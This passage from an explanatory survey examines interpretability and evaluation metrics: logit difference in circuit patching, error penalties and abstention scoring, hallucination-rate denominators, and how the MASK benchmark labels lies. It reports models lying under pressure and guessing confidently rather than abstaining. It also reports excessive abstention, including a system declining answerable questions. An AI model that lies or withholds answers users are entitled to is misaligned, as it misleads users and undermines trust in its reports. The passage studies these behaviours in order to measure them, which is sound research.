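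A researcher who looked only at changed answers would have ignored the illusory direction, but only because its effect was small. In a second experiment, on factual recall, similar illusory patches did change the model's answers. Neither kind of metric can show that the model normally uses what a patch activates.

### Exploration and confirmation

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference mainly for exploration, when researchers patch components one at a time to find candidates. It captures partial effects, whereas accuracy may attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the answer over the threshold. It also isolates the choice between the two names, so a head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged, even though "Mary" becomes more probable.

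The logit difference can produce false positives, however, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroyed all information about the names would bring it to about 0. On the usual scale, where the corrupted run is 0% and the clean run is 100%, this damage would count as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately.

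To confirm a proposed circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy a good metric for this, since getting the answer right is in some sense what matters. They suggest calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most if the results conflict.

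Probabilities have advantages too. They show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, which affects what the model writes. For example, "Paris" could stay 2 logits ahead of "Rome" while "London" overtook both. Probabilities also allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports both logits and probabilities in its study of how models answer multiple-choice questions.

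Studies of honesty need this kind of evidence when they make claims about behaviour. If a patch reduces a model's preference for a lie over the truth from 8 logits to 4, the patched component may well be involved in the lie. But if the lie and the truth are the only two candidates, the model would still tell the lie 98% of the time.

### Do circuits survive a change of metric?

The logit difference is now the usual choice for tasks with one right and one wrong answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap between its clean and corrupted values the canonical statistic for this kind of circuit analysis. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, follow Zhang and Nanda's recommendation but add that "No choice of m is perfect", where m is the metric. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

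f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched.

Components that work against the right answer also complicate faithfulness scores. Suppose m(∅) is 0, the helpful components add 5 to the logit difference and a negative head subtracts 1. The full model scores 4, but a circuit without the negative head scores 5, so its faithfulness is 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary metrics over a range of circuit sizes. The extra 0.25 improves the circuit's score on the first, the circuit performance ratio, but counts as an error on the second, the circuit-model distance. Some methods that compete with the best on the second metric do less well on the first. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure of the damage from patching the circuit itself, because a circuit can be faithful even if the model can do the task without it.

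Nanda co-wrote all three of the papers above that argue for the logit difference, so checks by other groups are useful:

- *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics and kept the logit difference, partly because the probability values were compressed.
- Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, got similar results with the logit difference and a form of KL divergence.
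- Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that KL divergence correlated strongly with how often a circuit and the full model gave different answers.

Studies still differ in whether they use logits or probabilities. Méloux and colleagues use the logit difference on two tasks but a difference in probabilities on a third, where the model has to complete a date with a later year and many answers are right. *Failure by Interference* (2025) uses a metric based on probabilities to find components and then logits to judge the circuit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses logits to locate components and a difference in probabilities to measure how far the model suppresses the right answer. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports both accuracy and logit difference.

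*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a much broader test, a search for GPT-2 small's circuit for the John-and-Mary task with 15,840 combinations of published settings. Code turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, two chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the metric lowered this to 59.4%, a larger drop than fixing any other setting produced. One of the two most common statements attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the other to late layers.

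The metric therefore mattered more than any other single choice, but standardising it would leave most of the disagreement in place. The size of its effect is hard to interpret because Mahale's selection rule kept nearly all the circuits for one metric but only about a third for the logit difference. Differences in circuit size also contribute a great deal, since the disagreement fell to 27.5% among circuits of equal size. The test covers one small model and one task, and its metrics don't include the plain probability of the right answer.

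Different circuits may also do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but in the four larger models a shared core kept at least 99% of their performance. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way, as they matched on which prompts they got right 60% of the time, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy. The two results are compatible, since Makou and colleagues varied the input words while Mahale also varied the metric and the method.

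Makou and colleagues found an even larger effect from the choice of which connections to keep when testing a circuit. Researchers can keep only the connections that the search selected, or every outgoing connection from the components involved, and papers can easily leave this choice unstated. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

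## Factual questions scored with and without a penalty for errors

Someone who tests a circuit can easily compute several metrics and compare them, but leaderboards for whole models usually give one number. For factual questions, that number is usually accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Under accuracy, "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer both score zero. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores better on average if it guesses a date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this example to argue that scoring by accuracy encourages hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

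The argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of them wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. But developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, and only one of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

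### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model that gives its answer a probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

from answering. This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if

p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being correct is above a threshold, which is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. Accuracy is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero and guessing never lowers the score. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 0.003 under accuracy and −0.99 at L = 1.

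Rewarding abstention creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t = L/(1 + L) and a wrong answer 0, then subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty scores of 1, 0 and −L. The two versions always rank models in the same order, but differences are much smaller on the reward scale when t is high. At t = 0.9, a difference of 1 between two penalty scores becomes 0.1 in reward.

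Whether a model should answer depends only on which side of t its probability of being correct falls, as with accuracy at a fixed threshold. With L = 3, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. The penalty for an error is L whether or not the model believed its answer, so these scores do not measure lying.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. OpenAI published the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for two of its models, and the scores below are calculated from these shares.

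| | GPT-5-mini (with reasoning) | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score at L = 0 (accuracy) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score at L = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Score at L = 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If L is the penalty for a wrong answer, a model's score is its share of right answers minus L times its share of wrong ones. o4-mini scores higher only if L is below 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04, which means a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right one does good. At L = 1, both models score below zero, the score of a model that always abstains. GPT-5-mini got 46% of the questions it attempted right and needed more than 50% to score above zero.

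Kalai and colleagues ran both models again and got a similar result, with accuracies of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. When they added an instruction never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

The rerun also shows how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. The instruction made it answer an additional 61.7% of all questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had originally answered, it got roughly 9% of the additional questions right, compared with 43% of the original ones.

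### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

Scoring by accuracy can also discourage developers from adding a safeguard. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple consistency check on four of the strongest models at the time. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The prompts did not mention any scoring rule.

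| Model | L = 0 | L = 0, with check | L = 1 | L = 1, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowers accuracy but raises the score at L = 1 for all four models. The score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so accuracy minus this score is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cuts wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%, which raises its score whenever L exceeds 7/30, or about 0.23. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, which loses the most right answers per error avoided, the check raises the score once L exceeds 0.53.

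Claude Opus 4.5 moves from last place at L = 0 to second at L = 1. It declined about a third of the questions, while the other three models answered at least 93%. At L = 0 it trailed GPT-5 by 0.12, which is too large a gap to be chance, but its lead of 0.02 at L = 1 could easily be chance. With the check, it is last at L = 1 too, because the check cut its share of wrong answers by only 10 percentage points, compared with 19 to 32 for the other three. Kalai and colleagues write that they did not intend a controlled comparison of models. They used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the changes in rank are better evidence about the metric than about the models.

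### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. Exams that deduct points for errors usually state this in their instructions, and Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models with what they call an open rubric. For L = 3, the prompt instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and states that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For L = 0, it instructs the model never to abstain and to make its best guess. With that instruction, a cautious model no longer loses accuracy by declining questions it could have guessed.

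The scores below are for the same four models without the consistency check. The scores for L = 3 and L = 9 come from Kalai and colleagues' supplementary data, as reprinted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

| Model | Stated L = 0 | Stated L = 1 | Stated L = 3 | Stated L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
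| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At L = 0, telling Claude the scoring rule raises its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, within 0.03 of Grok 4's. At L = 1, all four models score higher when told the penalty, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 improve more than Claude, which drops from second place to last. Claude had placed second without being told the penalty because it is cautious by default. The ranking at L = 9 is the reverse of the ranking at L = 0.

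At L = 3 and L = 9, every score is negative, so each model would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence.

They also report that the consistency check now helps all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, as a sensible developer would choose under that rule. The result therefore shows that developers can choose a suitable safeguard for each penalty when the rule is stated, which is weaker than showing that the original check no longer reduces accuracy.

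### Abstaining more without following the threshold

If a model abstains more after reading the rule, it may be comparing its confidence with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each came in three versions from successive stages of training. The 12 versions answered 500 trivia questions, with no rule or with a stated threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. In half of the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

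| Share of questions declined | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of 12 versions, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 versions, with "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with "I abstain" line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with "I abstain" line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a stricter threshold should raise it.

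Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so Moon tests two consequences. If changing the threshold doesn't affect this probability, a compliant model won't answer more questions when the threshold rises, and it won't answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. Without the "I abstain" line, an average of 13.5% of questions violated the second condition, and for the final version of OLMo 3 the figure was 40%. A model that ignores the threshold would pass both tests, so passing them doesn't prove compliance.

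The flat abstention rates with the line are harder to interpret, because a rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase. A model that gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should also decline every question at all three thresholds. The final OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the lowest threshold, and when it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. Four other models provide better evidence because they declined between 38% and 66% of questions, which left plenty of room to decline more. Their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points.

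Moon also ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt gave the model that probability, along with the answer and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually around the right threshold would also score well below 1, but 0.037 is very low even for a gradual response. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, it barely changed how often it abstained as the threshold changed.

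These results don't show that the proposal fails for stronger models. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, and their scores at L = 1 improved. But Moon's experiments show that a rise in abstention after adding a rule is weak evidence that the model follows the rule. Evaluators can check whether it does by repeating the questions at several thresholds.

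A developer could instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, recalibrated it on labelled answers, and passed on only the answers whose recalibrated probability was above the threshold. The method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it clearly outscored the "I abstain" line. But when it was recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on a harder set, it answered too many questions at 75% and scored worse than always abstaining.

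### Confidence that stays the same while the stakes rise

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to state a confidence with each answer, under prompts that set penalties of up to 100 per error. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 99%. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence, expected calibration error and Brier scores hardly changed. Their abstention rates hardly changed either, so their scores under the penalty collapsed. A study that reported only calibration would have missed this collapse.

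The table gives results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Each score is divided by 1 + L to keep it between −1 and 1.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
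| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The calibration is stable, but it is poor on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash would still score below zero if it answered only when its stated confidence was high enough, because that confidence is far too high. But all four models lose more by answering when their stated confidence is too low. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averages about 50%, and it answers anyway, although it would need at least 91% to justify answering. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from declining nearly every question, which is the right policy for a model that gets so few answers right.

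The prompts' wording may have contributed to the low abstention. Wang and colleagues tell the model in both prompts to provide its best answer. In the second, they also tell it to abstain if it isn't confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same insensitivity in 11 models on maths, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with a penalty of 100 and error rates above 10%. The models Kalai and colleagues tested were more responsive, perhaps because the prompt gave the threshold as a probability, while the other two studies gave only the points, so the model had to work out the threshold. SimpleQA's obscure questions may also be easier for a model to identify as ones it can't answer.

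### Who sets the penalty?

No single error penalty L suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that deducts 1 for each error. That penalty is appropriate only if people want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which seems reasonable for trivia but much too lenient for drug doses.

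The choice of scoring rule matters even more if developers train models on the score. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths with different penalties for wrong answers. The scores below follow from each version's shares of right and wrong answers.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
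| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each version does best at the penalty it trained with. Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, which few users would object to. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error avoided. A single model trained on varying penalties, with the current penalty stated in the prompt, changed its abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with 34 for the separate versions.

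If the prompt doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers, evaluators can publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions instead of choosing a penalty L. Readers can then compute the score for the L that fits their use, as with OpenAI's two models above. If the prompt states the penalty, evaluators need a separate run for each value of L, because the shares should change with it.

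The results also depend on what counts as an error. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared three commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Their employer, CustomGPT.ai, sells one of the three. Google's system had the highest accuracy (96.8%, against 94.8% for OpenAI's and 86.6% for CustomGPT.ai's), but with an unstated penalty of 4, OpenAI's came first. The study also counted any answer missing from the documents as an error, even if it was true, and reports that OpenAI's system leads at every penalty from 1 to 9. Without that rule, the published shares put Google's system slightly ahead at a penalty of 1 (0.938 against 0.929).

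### Ordinary questions and excessive caution

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use. A model might also learn to be careful only when it sees a scoring rule, which would raise its test scores without changing its behavior in ordinary conversations. Evaluators who want to know what users will experience should therefore leave the penalty out of the prompt and apply it when scoring the answers. Stating the penalty instead tests whether the model can adjust its caution when asked.

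A model could also score well by declining too often. How many points it loses by declining depends on how often it would have been right. With L = 4, a model that is right 97% of the time loses an expected 0.85 points whenever it declines. CustomGPT.ai's system was about that accurate when it answered, but it declined 11% of the questions, which helped to put it last of the three. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were cases where it abstained despite having retrieved text that contained the answer. On hard questions with a high penalty, a model loses almost nothing by declining. At a threshold of 90%, Moon's 12 versions would have scored only 0.047 higher by choosing perfectly which questions to answer than by always abstaining, on the scale where an abstention scores 0.9. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it learned to decline every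 puzzle.

Running the same questions with a stated penalty of zero helps to tell justified caution from excessive caution. GPT-5-mini correctly answered about 9% of the questions it had declined, so it lost little by declining them. OLMo 3 correctly answered 32% of those it had declined. That is still below the lowest threshold in Moon's test, but a user who didn't mind errors would have missed those correct answers.

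All these scores also depend on how abstentions are recognised. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and abstain do not cover a reply such as "I would guess 1912". A language model used as a grader counted 20% of replies from one reasoning version of OLMo 3 as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%. If the other 19% all counted as wrong answers under the rule, the choice of grader would change the score at L = 3 by 0.57, more than the difference between any two of Kalai and colleagues' models at that penalty.

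## Lie rates and hallucination rates with different denominators

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of all the questions, which is 54% of the questions it attempted and 33% of all the questions it did not answer correctly. Each figure could be called a hallucination rate, and only the denominator differs. Researchers who measure lying must also choose a denominator, because a model under pressure to lie may instead tell the truth or avoid the question. Which of two models looks more honest can depend on the denominator used.

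### Three metrics from one set of answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects from law to software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, though it states no numerical penalty. A grading model then labels each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the shares of these four labels, the metrics are:

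- accuracy = c
- net index = 100 × (c − i)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net index is 100 times the score at an error penalty of 1. The denominator of the hallucination rate is the share of replies that aren't correct, 1 − c.

Here are two invented models, with model Y shown again after it has learned some of the answers it used to decline.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Y after learning |
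| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right (accuracy) | 57% | 30% | 58% |
| Wrong | 37% | 12% | 12% |
| Abstained | 6% | 58% | 30% |
| Net index | 20 | 18 | 46 |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 39% | 29% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 17% | 29% |

X leads on accuracy and narrowly on the net index, but Y has a much lower hallucination rate. Y would overtake X on the index if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1.08 instead of 1.

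In the last column, Y correctly answers another 28% of the questions, all of which it used to decline, and makes no new errors. Its hallucination rate rises from 17% to 29% because those questions leave the denominator while its errors stay at 12% of all questions. Its error rate per attempt falls from 29% to 17%. Someone who looked only at the hallucination rate would conclude that Y had become less reliable.

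The grading rules also affect the rate. A partially correct answer counts in the denominator but not in the numerator, so it affects the rate in the same way as an abstention. So does a hedged guess. One of the grader's examples of an answer to count as not attempted is the reply that the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet".

### Reversals on the leaderboard

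The first results, from November 2025, contain several reversals. Of the figures below, the accuracies, the hallucination rates and the index for Claude 4.1 Opus are published. The rest are approximate values calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Net index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
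| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, Opus had the highest index and Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. But when Haiku answered, it was wrong more often than right, and about as often as GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit systems with search tools, because they identify many of the questions they need to look up. The hallucination rate is useful for that purpose, but a person who reads Haiku's answers without checking them needs the error rate among those answers.

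Artificial Analysis wrote in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. That statement compares wrong answers with right ones, so it rests on the net index, not the hallucination rate. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro took first place with an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 40% of all questions, fewer than GPT-5, but that its hallucination rate was near 85%, probably higher than GPT-5's.

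By September 2026, a different model led each of the three rankings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index (44), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%), and MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%). A model that declined every question would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0, which was enough for fourth place out of 36 in the original paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest possibly lowering the penalty to 0.5 in a later version.

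In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, because that rate divides the wrong answers by the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by the small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A reader who saw only these rates might think that Fable 5.2 invents an answer to more than half of all questions.

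People often quote figures like these without their denominator. The United Nations University, for example, repeats the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that hallucination rates across 26 top models ranged from 22% to 94%. Under Artificial Analysis's formula, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a 94% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to about 9% of all questions.

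### What version 1.1 changed

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the net score. Most models score lower than before, and the company warns against comparing the two versions.

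Removing easy questions affects the metrics differently. Suppose a model gets 60% of 6,000 questions right, 20% wrong and declines 20%. If the company removes 1,500 questions that the model got right, its accuracy falls to 47% and its net score from 40 to 20, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because correct answers were never in the denominator. (The new and corrected questions can change all three.)

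The company also combines many tests into an overall Intelligence Index. Of the index's 100 points, 10 depend on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5 on one minus the hallucination rate. Model X would get 6.4 of these 15 points and model Y 7.1, even though X has the higher net score.

This weighting can lower a model's score even when the model answers more questions correctly. With 79% right and 12% wrong, Fable 5.2 scores about 10.0 points. If it correctly answered another 5% of the questions, all ones it had abstained on, the higher accuracy would add 0.5 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75% and subtract 0.9. The net score would rise by 5 in the same case, so it is the safer summary of the two.

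### How MASK decides that a model has lied

A wrong answer in AA-Omniscience may be an honest mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure lying separately from accuracy. Like the organizers of the lie-detection contest, they label lies by comparing what a model says with what it believes. They wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", and tested models in three steps:

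1. They ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes/no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent or the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.
2. They give the model a prompt that creates pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
3. A judge model works out which value of the proposition each reply commits to, and a program compares the values. The reply under pressure is honest if it matches the belief and a lie if it contradicts it. If it commits to nothing, as with "some people say", it is evasive.

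Some prompts supply the relevant facts, so the researchers skip the first step for those examples. Accuracy compares the belief with the truth. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them, so roughly one label in seven is open to dispute.

### Where the evasive replies go

The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief count the same as honest replies. The table compares this score with the share of replies that were honest, and with the lie rate when only honest replies and lies are counted. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

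| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Lies among honest replies and lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 66.6% | 55% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

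Of the 32 models in the full results, Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score and also the lowest share of honest replies. It rarely lies because it rarely both has a consistent belief and commits to an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does best on the other two measures. Llama 3.1 405B's lie rate is 5.4 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a difference that chance would not easily produce. If evasions are left out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lower rate, but the difference is under two points and could well be chance.

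Leaving evasions out of the lie rate creates the same problem that the hallucination rate has. If a model is honest in 40 cases, lies in 40 and evades in 20, half of its clear replies are lies. If it then evades in 20 of the cases where it used to be honest, the lie rate rises to 67% even though it tells no new lies. The honesty score would stay at 60%, so it wouldn't show that the model had become more evasive.

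Whether evasion deserves credit depends on the request. A model is right to refuse to write disinformation, but if it dodges a direct question from its user, it withholds something the user wanted to know. MASK tests only for false statements and doesn't try to measure deception by omission.

Later papers sometimes describe the honesty score as the share of honest answers, although it also counts evasive ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's activations raised its "fraction of honest answers" from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. In the original results, that model was honest in 24.7% of cases and lied in 44.9%, for an honesty score of 55.1%. The study's starting figure is very close to that score, so it probably measured the share of answers that weren't lies. If so, lies fell from about 46% to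 as little as 19%, a large improvement, but the model may have become more honest, more evasive or both.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) likewise describes the score as the share of pressured prompts a model answers truthfully. It compares 12 models' scores with how often they win as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores and roughly average win rates, although the researchers had expected honest models to be worse at deceiving. A model can deceive well when a game calls for it and still avoid lying elsewhere, so there is little reason to expect one measure to predict the other.

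### Larger models and lies

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.873), while the honesty score tended to fall (−0.599). They conclude that scaling improves models' knowledge but not their honesty.

The denominator accounts for part of the second correlation. Small models often have no consistent belief, and a model without a belief can't lie by this definition. When the researchers excluded those cases, the correlation remained negative but became weaker. When they also ran each prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied even once, they found no correlation. It is therefore well supported that larger models are no more honest, but whether they are less honest depends on how the lie rate is calculated.

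The Qwen2.5 models show how the two effects combine:

| Qwen2.5 size (parameters) | Honest | Lie | Lies among honest replies and lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the lie rate grew by a factor of 3.2. The share of cases with a clear label, honest or lie, grew by a factor of 2.3, and the share of lies among those cases grew by a factor of 1.4. Most of the increase therefore came from the larger models more often having beliefs and committing to answers, but they also lied more often when they did. Lies made up 49% of the smallest model's clearly labeled cases, which may be due to chance, since random answers to yes/no questions would contradict a belief half the time.

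### Role-play in the numerator

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether all the labelled lies are attempts to deceive. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply describes its rigid posture and steady voice in stage directions, then assures the President that all is secure. MASK would label this a lie, but the model seems to have been writing fiction.

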